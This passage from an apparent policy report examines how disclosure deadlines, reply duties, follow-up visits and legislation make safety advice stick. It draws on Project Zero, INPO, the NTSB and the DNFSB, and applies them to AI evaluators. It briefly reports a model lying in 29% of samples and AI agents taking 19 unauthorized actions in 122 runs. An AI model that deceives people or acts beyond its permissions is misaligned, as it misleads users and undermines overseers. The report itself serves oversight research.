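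The complaint almost certainly prompted Tesla's fix, because the fix matched the complaint, it came within days, and the chief executive announced it in reply. But Tesla might have acted just as fast after a private phone call, because it had no reason to want long stopping distances.

Developers can often change AI safeguards as quickly as Tesla can change its brakes, but customers have less reason to care about them. A driver can die in a car that crumples, whereas a company that uses GPT-5.5 to write software loses nothing directly if a criminal uses the same model for hacking. Staff and officials will probably react more than customers to that sort of risk.

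### Deadlines for fixing software flaws

Security researchers routinely use the threat of publicity. Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products, and sets a deadline with each report. The steps below follow Google Project Zero (2019), as updated in July 2025, and Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

- The team privately sends the vendor a detailed description of the flaw and allows 90 days for a fix.
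- If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it.
- If the vendor doesn't, the team publishes at the deadline.
- A vendor that will have a fix within 14 days of the deadline can ask for a grace period. The team then normally publishes 120 days after its original report.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

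The team has carried out the threat against powerful companies. It added the grace period in 2015 after publishing flaws that Apple and Microsoft had failed to fix in time, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). Vendors therefore had good reason to believe that the team would enforce later deadlines.

According to Security Magazine, Project Zero said when it revised its policy for 2020 that vendors were fixing 97.7% of the flaws it reported to them within 90 days. This rate avoids some of the problems with the NTSB's, because every vendor gets the same amount of time and an unfixed flaw counts as a failure once the time is up. But it doesn't show how many flaws vendors would have fixed within 90 days without a deadline. Project Zero also said that vendors had become much faster, which fits with deadlines working, but vendors may also have become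 faster because they were investing more in security.

A better test would compare similar flaws that researchers reported with and without a deadline. Failing that, someone could check whether fixes cluster just before day 90. A cluster would show that the deadline affects vendors' schedules, but not necessarily that it speeds up fixes, since some vendors might be putting off work they could have finished in a month.

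Deadlines can also encourage quick but incomplete fixes. In 2020 Project Zero began waiting the full 90 days by default before publishing, even when the vendor fixed the flaw early, partly to encourage more thorough fixes. It also stopped giving vendors a new deadline when a fix was incomplete. Project Zero now publishes 30 days after the fix if the vendor meets the deadline. These changes suggest that even an experienced team finds it hard to reward both speed and quality.

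In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial of earlier publicity. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would name the vendor and product and give the date of the report and the deadline, but keep the technical details private until later. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security expert Schneier (2025) had mixed feelings about the change. The team has continued its public list of such reports in 2026. An AI evaluator could use a similar notice to show that a developer has a serious problem to fix, without telling criminals how to exploit it.

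### Private ratings for nuclear plants

The strongest counterexample to the case for publicity is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American nuclear industry set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. INPO reviews how well companies run their plants and keeps its ratings confidential, but chief executives and insurers see them. According to an INPO executive in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), reviewers write up an "area for improvement" when they see a large enough gap. Companies can also compare their plants' performance with the rest of the industry.

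Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and to harsh but private reviews, rather than to public embarrassment. American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% in the three years before the article. INPO may deserve some of the credit, but operators also gained decades of experience and faced a demanding regulator, and running time is only an indirect measure of safety.

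INPO's advice is private, but companies have strong reasons to follow it. A serious accident at one plant could bring new rules or a loss of public support for every plant, so executives at other companies want a badly run plant to improve. INPO says in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that the industry has given it "ample authority to bring pressure for change" on its members.

Insurance may add to that pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). A company with a poor rating would have trouble finding another insurer if this one raised its price.

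The NRC, which licenses reactors, is another possible source of pressure. GAO (1991) reviewed the NRC's relationship with INPO at the request of two congressmen, who thought INPO's evaluations could usefully supplement the NRC's own work. A plant manager who ignores INPO therefore risks trouble with the chief executive, the insurer and possibly the regulator, even if the report never becomes public.

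AI developers have less reason to discipline one another. They compete for the same customers, no single insurer covers them all, and none of them needs a license to release a model. They do share the risk that one company's disaster will lead to strict rules for everyone. The auditors they agreed to hire under the September 2026 accord will report to board committees, so they would have access to company leadership, as INPO does, but not the support of an insurer or a regulator.

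### When an evaluator should publish

An evaluator most needs publicity when it asks for something expensive, such as a delay, and has no regulator, insurer or board to act on its advice. Publicity will work best if the evaluator tests several named models in the same way and reports a result outsiders can understand. For a cheap repair, telling the developer privately may be enough, though a later public retest would still show whether the repair worked.

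Private pressure can replace publicity if the finding reaches someone who can overrule the managers in charge of the launch or penalize them for ignoring it. A confidential report that goes only to the developer's safety team doesn't meet that condition, because the team may agree with the report and still lose the argument over the release date.

Publishing can also make people less candid. Plant workers will probably tell INPO's reviewers more about their mistakes if they don't expect those mistakes to be made public, and the same goes for AI engineers who talk to METR. An evaluator could keep interviews and technical details private while publishing its conclusions. It should also hold back working attack methods until the developer has had time to respond.

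Losing access is a more serious risk for AI evaluators than for most of the testers above. The face-analysis auditors, Euro NCAP and Consumer Reports used products that any customer could buy, and Project Zero can examine much of the software it tests without the vendor's permission. But an evaluator usually needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and an embarrassed developer might refuse next time. AISI has published unflattering findings and still receives models, so publication doesn't always end access, but outsiders can't see which findings evaluators have softened to keep it.

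An evaluator can reduce this risk by agreeing with the developer before the test on what it will publish and when. Publication is then less likely to look like retaliation, and the developer can't make it depend on a good result. A period as long as Project Zero's 90 days would often run past an AI launch. The threat of publicity can affect the launch only if the developer knows, before releasing the model, that the finding will come out.

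## Checking whether reply duties and follow-up make advice stick

Publicity works only if buyers, staff or officials react to a finding. An adviser can also keep asking the recipient what it has done in response, and some laws require the recipient to answer. The table separates four tools that advisers often combine.

| Tool | What it costs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
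| Deadline to reply | One letter from the recipient | Silence | An empty reply |
| Duty to accept or give reasons | Time for the recipient's managers and lawyers to agree on a position | Open refusal and the grounds for it | A promise that nobody keeps |
| Public tracking | Staff who read updates and argue over them for years | Missed deadlines and stalled work | Work that exists only on paper |
| Return visit or retest | Experts' time, plus access to the site or model | Whether the fix exists and works | Whether the advice caused it |

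When a coroner in England and Wales concludes from an investigation that a person or organization could prevent further deaths, the coroner sends them a Prevention of Future Deaths report. The recipient has 56 days to reply with what it has done or will do, or to explain why it proposes no action. Nobody systematically checks whether the promised action follows. Reply rates therefore don't show whether recipients acted, since a hospital can reply on time with a plan it later drops, or change its procedures without replying.

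### The NTSB's procedure

The NTSB uses the first three tools. A recommendation to the US transport secretary goes through these steps:

1. The NTSB sends the recommendation. The U.S. Code's *Title 49* gives the secretary 90 days to answer in writing that the department will adopt it, adopt part of it or refuse. Whatever the department adopts needs a timetable, and whatever it refuses needs reasons.
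2. The NTSB puts the recommendation and the reply in a free online database.
3. NTSB staff assess the reply and draft a letter that classifies it as acceptable or unacceptable. The board's members must approve the classification. Until they do, the status is "Open—Response Received", according to the NTSB's *Status Explanation*.
4. While the recommendation stays open, the NTSB expects news at every significant milestone and at least once a year, as the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* tells recipients.
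5. The board eventually votes to close the recommendation, whether or not the secretary has complied.

The NTSB also asks companies and states to reply within 90 days, but this statute doesn't bind them. Even so, among recommendations closed in 2025, those to companies and states were more often closed as acceptable than those to federal transport agencies. The duty to reply probably didn't cause the agencies' lower rate, since regulators tend to get the harder requests.

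In July 2026, the transport department replaced its 1994 order on its side of the procedure. The new order requires each of the department's agencies to meet the NTSB at least quarterly and to tell the department's policy office about serious disagreements, including those over cost (Department of Transportation, 2026). Each agency must also report its next steps on every open recommendation by December 1 each year. The rule on disagreements may matter most, because it takes a stalled recommendation to people senior to those who stalled it. But the order also offers a gentler way to say no, by having agencies identify "barriers that prevent adopting the recommendation" where the statute lets the secretary "refuse".

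Tracking recommendations takes a lot of correspondence. In 2025 the NTSB analyzed 132 replies, held 62 meetings and made 138 follow-up calls and emails, or about 2.7 exchanges for each of the year's 125 closures. The replies may still be too few, because federal transport agencies alone should have sent 197 yearly updates on recommendations that were open with an unacceptable response. One letter can cover several recommendations, so the real gap is smaller, but some recipients have probably stopped writing.

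An AI evaluator that made 20 recommendations a year, with two or three exchanges with the developer about each, would have about one exchange a week. Even a small nonprofit could handle that. A 90-day deadline for replies is a bigger problem. The voluntary US framework for testing AI models gives the government up to 30 days to test a model before the developer's first limited release, so a reply on day 90 could arrive two months after that release.

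The duty to reply to recommendations hasn't produced agreement in aviation. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that about one in three of the 187 open recommendations to the FAA had received an unacceptable response. Nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had ended with unacceptable action or been replaced after another crash.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

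Congress wrote stronger reply rules for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which it created in 1988. The board oversees safety at about 100 facilities where the Department of Energy does nuclear weapons work or handles the resulting waste. It has about 110 staff, including inspectors based at five of the department's ten sites, but it cannot regulate or fine the department. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the law was designed to keep the department from easily dismissing the board's advice.

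The DNFSB publishes each recommendation for public comment. The energy secretary then has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part. If the secretary accepts, the department must send the DNFSB a plan within another 90 days. It must carry out the plan within a year or tell Congress why it is late and when it will finish. Department of Energy (2026) acknowledges that the work usually takes longer than a year. If the secretary rejects all or part of a recommendation, the DNFSB can reaffirm it, and the secretary then issues a final decision with reasons.

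The Department of Energy's *Recommendation Documents* lists 63 recommendations since 1990, of which 60 are closed. The campaign group Savannah River Site Watch said the department refused a recommendation for the first time in September 2019. If that is right, energy secretaries have accepted at least part of 62 of the 63, or 98%.

The DNFSB has also made far fewer recommendations over time, with 31 from 1990 through 1994 and only four in the past ten years. The department may have fixed the worst problems early, or the board may now save formal recommendations for cases where it expects the department to accept them.

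### A refusal and an acceptance

In 2019, the department refused the DNFSB's request for stronger controls at its tritium buildings at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The DNFSB had warned that an accident there could expose a significant number of people to doses high enough to cause acute radiation sickness or death.

According to *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* (Leone, 2020), the DNFSB feared that the department had refused because most of the people at risk were the department's own employees and contractors. That raised the question of whether the DNFSB could make recommendations about those workers. The department avoided a legal fight over the question and published its final decision in the Federal Register (2020) exactly a year after the recommendation.

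The DNFSB kept asking about safety improvements at the tritium buildings after the department refused its advice. In October 2023 it requested a yearly report and briefing on them, and the department delivered both in May 2025. By then, almost six years after the refusal, the department was reporting progress on much the same problem.

A recommendation that the department partly accepted has gone less well. In February 2020 the DNFSB called for changes to the department's nuclear safety requirements. After the secretary accepted part of the recommendation, the DNFSB revised and reaffirmed it. The Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision and Reasoning* (2021) came out 20 months after the original recommendation. By the end of September 2024, the department had completed 11 of the 17 milestones in its plan. It later paused work on its safety standards to address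 executive orders. In a letter to Congress, DNFSB (2026) reported that the department had met none of the commitments in its plans that were due or overdue in the first half of 2026.

Counting acceptances would make the tritium case a failure and the safety requirements at least a partial success, but the count would be a poor guide to what the department did next.

### The DNFSB in 2026

The DNFSB should have five members and needs three for a quorum. It has lacked a quorum since January 2025, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), and by July 2026 it had one member. After a year without a quorum, it can no longer hold hearings or issue the recommendations that trigger the secretary's duty to reply, though that duty is still law.

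The department has also restricted what the DNFSB can see. In fiscal 2025 it answered 181 requests for information with more than 3,000 documents. In the first half of 2026, by the DNFSB's count, it explicitly denied eight requests, including one for access to a regular call between officials and nuclear weapons sites about safety problems. Because of access problems, the DNFSB could not review electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current at the Pantex plant in Texas. The department said, among other reasons, that some material was for internal use or outside the DNFSB's mission.

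Outsiders know about the denials because the law requires the DNFSB to list them for Congress every six months. But the DNFSB has stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it works with the department on a review of sensitive documents, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The department had not responded to the July letter when that article appeared.

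GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that an earlier department order, issued in 2018, restricted the DNFSB's access in ways that had no basis in law. The department replaced the order, and Congress then directed the two agencies to write an agreement on access. The DNFSB now regards many of the new restrictions as breaches of that agreement.

Rules requiring a reply therefore depend on an adviser that can still act and on someone, in this case Congress, who will defend that adviser. AISI and METR are in a weaker position than the DNFSB, which lost some access despite its legal right to "prompt and unfettered access".

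### Going back to check

Advisers cannot tell from a letter whether a repair works, so some return to look. When a host country asks, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear body, sends experts to review how safely a nuclear plant operates. About 18 months later, three to five of them go back to interview staff, read documents and inspect the plant, according to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*. At 35 follow-up visits between 2012 and 2018, the IAEA judged more than 95% of its findings "resolved or in satisfactory progress".

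That figure combines finished and unfinished work. A plant that had fixed 95 of 100 problems would get the same score as one that had fixed 30 and was making satisfactory progress on 65. The plants are also unusually willing participants, because their governments asked for the review and the IAEA agrees with each host on which areas to examine.

Still, a plant manager who knows that inspectors will return has a reason to finish the work. That effect would be hard to measure using missions from before 1989, when follow-up visits began, because the IAEA has no comparable check on what those plants did.

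A successful follow-up visit shows only that the developer was following the advice at the time. The US Chemical Safety Board periodically surveys major recommendations it has closed to check whether recipients still follow them, according to its *Recommendation Statuses*. An AI evaluator would need to check far more often, since a safeguard that works on one model may be missing or weaker on the next.

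### Replies without change

An adviser can get a careful answer to every letter and still change very little. In December 2024 the DNFSB asked the energy department for its plans to move older facilities from a 1994 standard for safety analyses to a 2014 one. It also asked for the reasons if any facility would not move within five years. The department replied in June 2025 and gave a briefing in September. It said it had no department-wide schedule, would decide case by case and considered the older method acceptable. The department's report lists the request as answered, although the answer did not commit any facility to any action.

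An agency can also carry out a recommendation just by publishing advice. After an anchor struck an underwater pipeline off California and oil leaked in 2021, the NTSB asked the federal pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging companies to use safety management systems. The regulator published it in March 2025, and the NTSB reported the recommendation as adopted, although pipeline companies are still free to ignore the bulletin.

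Recipients have good reasons to answer this way. A refusal with reasons gives critics something to attack, and doing the work costs money, while a promise requires little until someone checks it. A law that requires reasons for refusal but not for delay therefore makes it easiest to accept the advice and then go slowly. American law partly closes this gap by requiring the energy department to explain late plans to Congress, and the transport secretary to explain missed deadlines in a yearly report on recommendations about airlines.

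An adviser can make empty replies easier to spot by publishing the share of its recommendations that got a reply next to the share that recipients have completed. It can also ask questions that are hard to answer vaguely, such as "How often does this attack succeed on the launch version?" rather than "What steps have you taken?"

### Whether follow-up causes the change

The DNFSB has also received advice, which allows a rough comparison between advisers that follow up and one that does not. By GAO's count, the DNFSB had addressed all 26 management recommendations from GAO and an inspector general, both of which follow up on their advice. It had fully addressed only ten of 15 from the National Academy of Public Administration, which does not follow up. If follow-up made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance that all five recommendations not fully addressed came from the academy.

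Three things weaken this comparison. According to a note in GAO's report, the inspector general had not yet closed four of its 26 recommendations. If those four count as unfinished, the rates are 85% for the inspector general and 67% for the academy, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time. The advice also differed, since one of the academy's five unfinished recommendations was to refresh the DNFSB's membership, which only the president and the Senate can do. GAO's analysts also graded the academy's advice themselves but accepted the inspector general's own grades.

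A January 2019 law requires federal agencies to publish their open audit recommendations, with the status of each, in their yearly budget requests. The Department of Energy's *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting* is one such list. But the share of GAO recommendations implemented within four years was lower in fiscal 2024, when the rule had covered the recommendations for all four years, than from fiscal 2015 through fiscal 2020.

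The rule clearly didn't bring a large improvement. Other changes may have hidden a small effect, or the rule may have added little because GAO was already tracking these recommendations publicly.

Whether advice is adopted can depend more on the advice itself than on tracking. In 2021 GAO reported that the energy department had implemented 79% of its recommendations within four years, but only four of 20 priority ones in about a year. At that pace, the department would implement about 59% of the priority ones in four years. GAO tracks both kinds, so the priority ones probably take longer because they are harder. Urgency can speed up adoption. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB made urgent recommendations that March and says the transport secretary acted on them immediately, which a 30-day deadline for replying can hardly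 explain.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of tracking from the effects of the advice's importance or difficulty. Follow-up probably helps most with work the recipient has agreed to do but might otherwise neglect, since a reminder adds no new argument for someone who disagrees.

A 2010 law allows a better comparison, because it required the transport secretary to report to Congress each year on recommendations about airlines but not on those about private flying. Researchers could use the NTSB's database to compare how often the FAA completed each kind of recommendation within five years, before and after the law. But the law also required other airline safety measures, so even this comparison would not isolate the report's effect.

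An AI evaluator could run a cleaner test by following up on a randomly chosen half of its minor findings and then retesting all of them. With 20 findings in each half, if developers fixed 80% of those followed up and 50% of the rest, the difference would be only just large enough to distinguish from chance, so several evaluators would probably have to pool their results.

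## Checking whether links to law make advice stick

A developer can reply to every letter from an evaluator and still refuse its advice. Law can make refusal harder. A legislature can turn the advice into a requirement, or a regulator with existing power to make rules can act on it. Even a law that only looks likely can help, because a developer that may soon have to do the work anyway loses less by doing it early.

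That last effect is weaker when developers don't know what the law will require, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an outside testing program would cost a developer $20 million, and the developer sees a 60% chance that a law will require the same program next year. Waiting has an expected cost of $12 million, so starting now costs $8 million more. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the law, if it passes, will require something different and the developer will have to start again at the same cost. Starting now then costs $26 million on average, which is $14 million more than waiting.

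The NTSB has twice spent decades recommending a safety device that Congress took up around the time of a deadly collision. Both cases show how advice becomes law.

### Positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) slows or stops a train automatically when the crew misses a signal or drives too fast. The NTSB first asked for something like it in 1970, after a commuter train hit a work train in Darien, Connecticut. It wanted the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, to study whether to require automatic controls at points where passenger trains meet other trains.

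According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, a 1947 order required railroads that ran trains at 80 miles per hour or more to install automatic stopping, automatic speed control or signals inside the cab. The FRA reviewed that threshold in 1983 and kept it. After a 1996 collision in Silver Spring, Maryland, killed 11 people, the NTSB asked the FRA to require train control on all track used by passenger railroads. The FRA replied in 1998 that the technology was expensive and that the cost might force service cuts and push passengers into less safe forms of transport.

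The FRA had a respectable case for not requiring PTC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Railroad Safety Programs*, an advisory committee estimated that equipping the largest freight railroads would cost between $1.2 billion and $7.8 billion over 20 years, while the accidents avoided would be worth $850 million at most. In 2005 the FRA set performance standards for PTC but did not make anyone install it. Its later estimates looked even worse, with safety benefits of $90 million a year against $850 million a year for maintenance alone. The NTSB doesn't have to show that its advice is worth the money, but a regulator usually has to show that its rules are, so it can turn down advice that would clearly save lives.

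Congress can ignore that test. In 2005 a train carrying chlorine hit a parked train in South Carolina, and nine people died. The accident helped prompt a 2007 bill to require PTC in certain circumstances. The House passed its version in October 2007 by 377 votes to 38, and the Senate passed a different one on August 1, 2008. Six weeks later a commuter train and a freight train collided head-on at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. The commuter train's engineer apparently missed a red signal while texting. The bill became law on October 16, 34 days after the crash.

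The law gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install PTC on lines with regular passenger service and on busy freight lines that carry certain toxic materials. Most railroads could not meet the deadline, partly because of problems with radio spectrum and incompatible software. Congress moved it to 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed all the hardware. By mid-2018, PTC was running on 66% of the required freight route miles but only 2% of the passenger network. Two fatal crashes happened during the extension where installation was unfinished.

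Railroads met the final deadline of December 31, 2020, half a century after the first recommendation. The NTSB (2021) then closed three recommendations to individual railroads as "acceptable action", including one that followed the Silver Spring collision. By its count, it had investigated 154 accidents since 1969 that PTC could have prevented.

The railroads had a legal deadline for PTC, and before the law they had mostly decided against it. Some had developed early versions from 1983 onward and concluded that a national system would not be worth the cost. Those closures look like successes for advice in the NTSB's adoption statistics, but the NTSB deserves credit for them mainly to the extent that its advice helped produce the law.

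### The collision near Reagan airport

After an airliner and an army helicopter collided in January 2025, the FAA acted on the most urgent advice within days of receiving it. The NTSB (2025) reported on March 11 that helicopters on one route could pass only about 75 feet below planes landing at Washington's Reagan airport. It asked the FAA to ban helicopters on that route when certain runways were in use, and to find another route. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accepted both recommendations the same day, and by March 14 the FAA (2025) was permanently closing part of the route.

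However, Michigan Public (2025) reported that Duffy had already restricted helicopters temporarily, until March 31. The Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Permanent FAA Actions* (2025) calls the decision a continuation of his earlier action. So the advice didn't prompt the original restrictions, though it may have led Duffy to make them permanent.

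The NTSB's final report in January 2026 made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The FAA published its replies in May, on the last day of its 90-day window. The FAA said it had fully addressed six recommendations and would fully address more than half by the end of the year, but many replies promised only to review or evaluate the advice, according to The Air Current. In September the NTSB rated 11 of the 33 replies unacceptable (Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*).

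The main dispute is over ADS-B, a system for tracking aircraft. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In shows pilots nearby aircraft. The FAA requires only ADS-B Out, and only in busy airspace. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said ADS-B In could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before it.

In its May reply, the FAA promised to start writing a rule on ADS-B equipment but added that legislation could dictate the timing or the approach. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in July that the FAA could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The pending bills had given the FAA a reason to wait, much like the uncertain law in the calculation above. But they can't fully explain the delay, because the NTSB had pressed for ADS-B In since 2008, and as recently as 2024, before any such bill existed,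 the FAA had repeated that it would not add requirements.

The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025, but it fell one vote short in the House, where fast-track rules required a two-thirds majority. The Pentagon opposed it over cost and the security of military flights. The House wrote its own bill, the ALERT Act, which supporters called more responsive to the NTSB's advice. The NTSB's leaders disagreed and refused to support the bill as introduced, according to Flying's *NTSB Says ALERT Act Falls Short of Safety Goals*.

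The table compares the advice on ADS-B with the ALERT Act, as the NTSB analyzed it, and with the compromise congressional leaders announced on December 7, 2026.

| Subject | NTSB's advice | ALERT Act, as the NTSB read it | December compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In on civilian aircraft | Required wherever ADS-B Out is | Equipment "capable" of receiving signals, with many aircraft covered only near certain airports | Required, by 2031 |
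| ADS-B In on military aircraft | Required in the same airspace | Not required; the defense secretary chooses the technology | Required, except on special high-security missions |
| Military use of ADS-B Out | Crews must be allowed to switch it on in flight | Fighters, bombers and some other aircraft need not broadcast | Routine and training-type flights lose their exemption |

In its clause-by-clause analysis of the bill, the NTSB lists only seven of the 50 recommendations as met, at least in intent, or exceeded. The bill often called for a committee or a study where the NTSB had asked for a change. For example, the NTSB wanted better warnings for controllers when two aircraft are on course to collide, and the bill would have set up a task force to plan them. A bill can therefore mention nearly all of an adviser's recommendations but carry out few of them. The House passed the ALERT Act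 in April by 396 votes to 10.

By July 27 Congress had left for summer recess without a final bill. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) acknowledged lawmakers' progress but complained that many serious safety gaps were no closer to being fixed. Negotiators settled the rules for civilian aircraft in November (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*) and those for military aircraft three weeks later.

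The compromise, also called the ROTOR Act, is much closer to the advice than the ALERT Act was. It gives the FAA a year to align its rules with the narrower military exemption and orders outside audits of how agencies use that exemption (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). Leaders announced the deal before Congress had voted on it, and expected to attach it to a large year-end package (ABC News, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026). The date for ADS-B In is 2031 (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026), 23 years after the NTSB began asking for it, and the history of PTC suggests that the date could slip.

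### Advice or deaths

Before the Chatsworth collision, both chambers had already passed rail safety bills, and a PTC deadline was among the main provisions under debate. The crash therefore wasn't the source of the requirement, though it sped up the final vote and may have made the terms stricter. Lawmakers still tend to credit the disaster, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *FACT SHEET* begins its explanation of why Congress required PTC with Chatsworth. Advice wasn't the only cause either, because earlier deaths had helped to start the bill.

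The case that deaths prompted action is stronger for ADS-B In. By the time of the Washington collision in January 2025, the NTSB had been giving advice on it for 17 years, including a narrower recommendation after two tour planes collided in Alaska in 2019, but none of this had produced a mandate. Victims' relatives repeatedly lobbied for one at the Capitol, and the Senate passed it less than a year after the collision. It seems unlikely that Congress would have acted when it did without the crash.

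The advice still shaped what Congress did. After a helicopter and an airliner collided, lawmakers could have only moved helicopter routes or cut flights. Instead they chose a particular device that the NTSB had been recommending since 2008, and such a close match is good evidence of influence.

In both cases, then, advice had a large influence on what Congress required, although the timing depended a lot on deaths. Two cases that ended in legislation (or nearly did) can't show how often this happens. Most of the 154 accidents that PTC could have prevented led to no law, and plenty of good advice has presumably never had a disaster to draw attention to it.

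AI evaluators would benefit from having precise requirements ready before lawmakers want them. The NTSB asked the House to replace the ALERT Act's wording on ADS-B In with an order that the FAA carry out the NTSB's recommendation, cited by number. Congress had used this approach after the investigations into Boeing's 737 MAX. Lawmakers couldn't do the same with a finding that doesn't recommend an action, such as Apollo's finding that GPT-5.5 lied in 29% of samples.

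### What law attaches to an AI evaluation

No law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to follow an outside evaluator's advice. Some laws do give a finding other consequences.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What an evaluator's finding triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models | A regulator's power to investigate and restrict |
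| EU code of practice | Voluntary | A duty to consider and report the finding |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A duty to disclose evaluators' involvement; liability for misleading statements |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Nothing yet; similar duties to California's later |
| UK testing | No law | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal in Congress | A regulator's power to block a dangerous model |
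| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | A regulator's power to withhold approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A regulator's power; developers would also be liable for some harms, whatever evaluators found |

The European Union has the strongest link between evaluation and law. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 lets it ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the developer instead promises to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

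Article 90 lets a panel of independent scientists send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to. METR or AISI could pass a finding to the panel or the Commission, but neither can issue an alert itself. Like the American reactor committee, the panel advises a regulator that can act, but AI models, unlike reactors, don't need a license first.

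The EU's voluntary code of practice asks more of developers before release. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders test a model for the most serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and found no qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few organizations can do the testing. The developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it must tell the Commission how outside evaluators informed its decision, so dismissing an alarming finding leaves a record that investigators can use.

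California's SB 53 relies on public disclosure and on developers' own promises. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to follow the evaluators' advice, but they must comply with their own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

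An evaluator's finding can matter in a California court in two ways. If a company's framework commits it to fix certain problems before release, a finding that one remains could help show a violation. The finding could also help show that a reassuring statement was misleading. Companies can limit the first risk by promising less, a weakness of any law that enforces promises companies write themselves. New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's approach.

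Britain has no such law. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament on July 8, 2026, that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but he pointed out that AISI already gets early access to the main models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) links the debate's new urgency to tests later that month, in which AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents in 122 runs. Those tests came too late to have prompted Narayan's remark. By early August the government had still not committed to compulsory testing.

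A British law would have to define what developers must submit. eWeek notes that testing the model alone may miss what an agent can do once it has internet access, credentials and permission to run commands. A law covering only the model could therefore leave out the behavior that worried people in July.

The American proposals go furthest. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026, describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which is a veto. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to judge danger without them. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make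 developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

None of the three bills is law. The federal framework for testing hacking abilities is voluntary for now, although in June 2026 the government cut off access to a model it was worried about without any of these bills. If one passed, the new regulator would decide how much weight to give a finding by METR or Apollo. The FAA and the FRA could have acted on the NTSB's advice for years and mostly chose not to.

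### Whether developers would share less

The main objection to linking evaluators' advice to law is that developers may give evaluators less of the information they depend on. A developer that lets METR read its internal documents today might refuse if a bad finding could lead to a fine or a forced delay. It might also run fewer tests or avoid writing down the results.

Transport regulators have acted on this worry. The FRA set up a trial program that lets railroad workers report near misses in confidence, without punishment for them or the participating railroads. According to the Congressional Research Service, a similar program contributed to better aviation safety. Federal law also bars people from using the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. These protections are evidence that officials expect punishment to discourage candor, but they don't show how much it does. An engineer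 reporting a mistake is also in a different position from a company deciding whether to let in an evaluator.

The law requiring positive train control (PTC) on railroads offers evidence that companies rearrange their business to escape a duty. It covered many freight lines only because they carried toxic materials, so a railroad could avoid installing PTC on a line by rerouting those cargoes. The Federal Railroad Administration accepted this in 2012, and the change was expected to remove about 10,000 of the 70,000 miles first covered. If a duty depended on a test result, an AI developer could similarly avoid it by not running the test.

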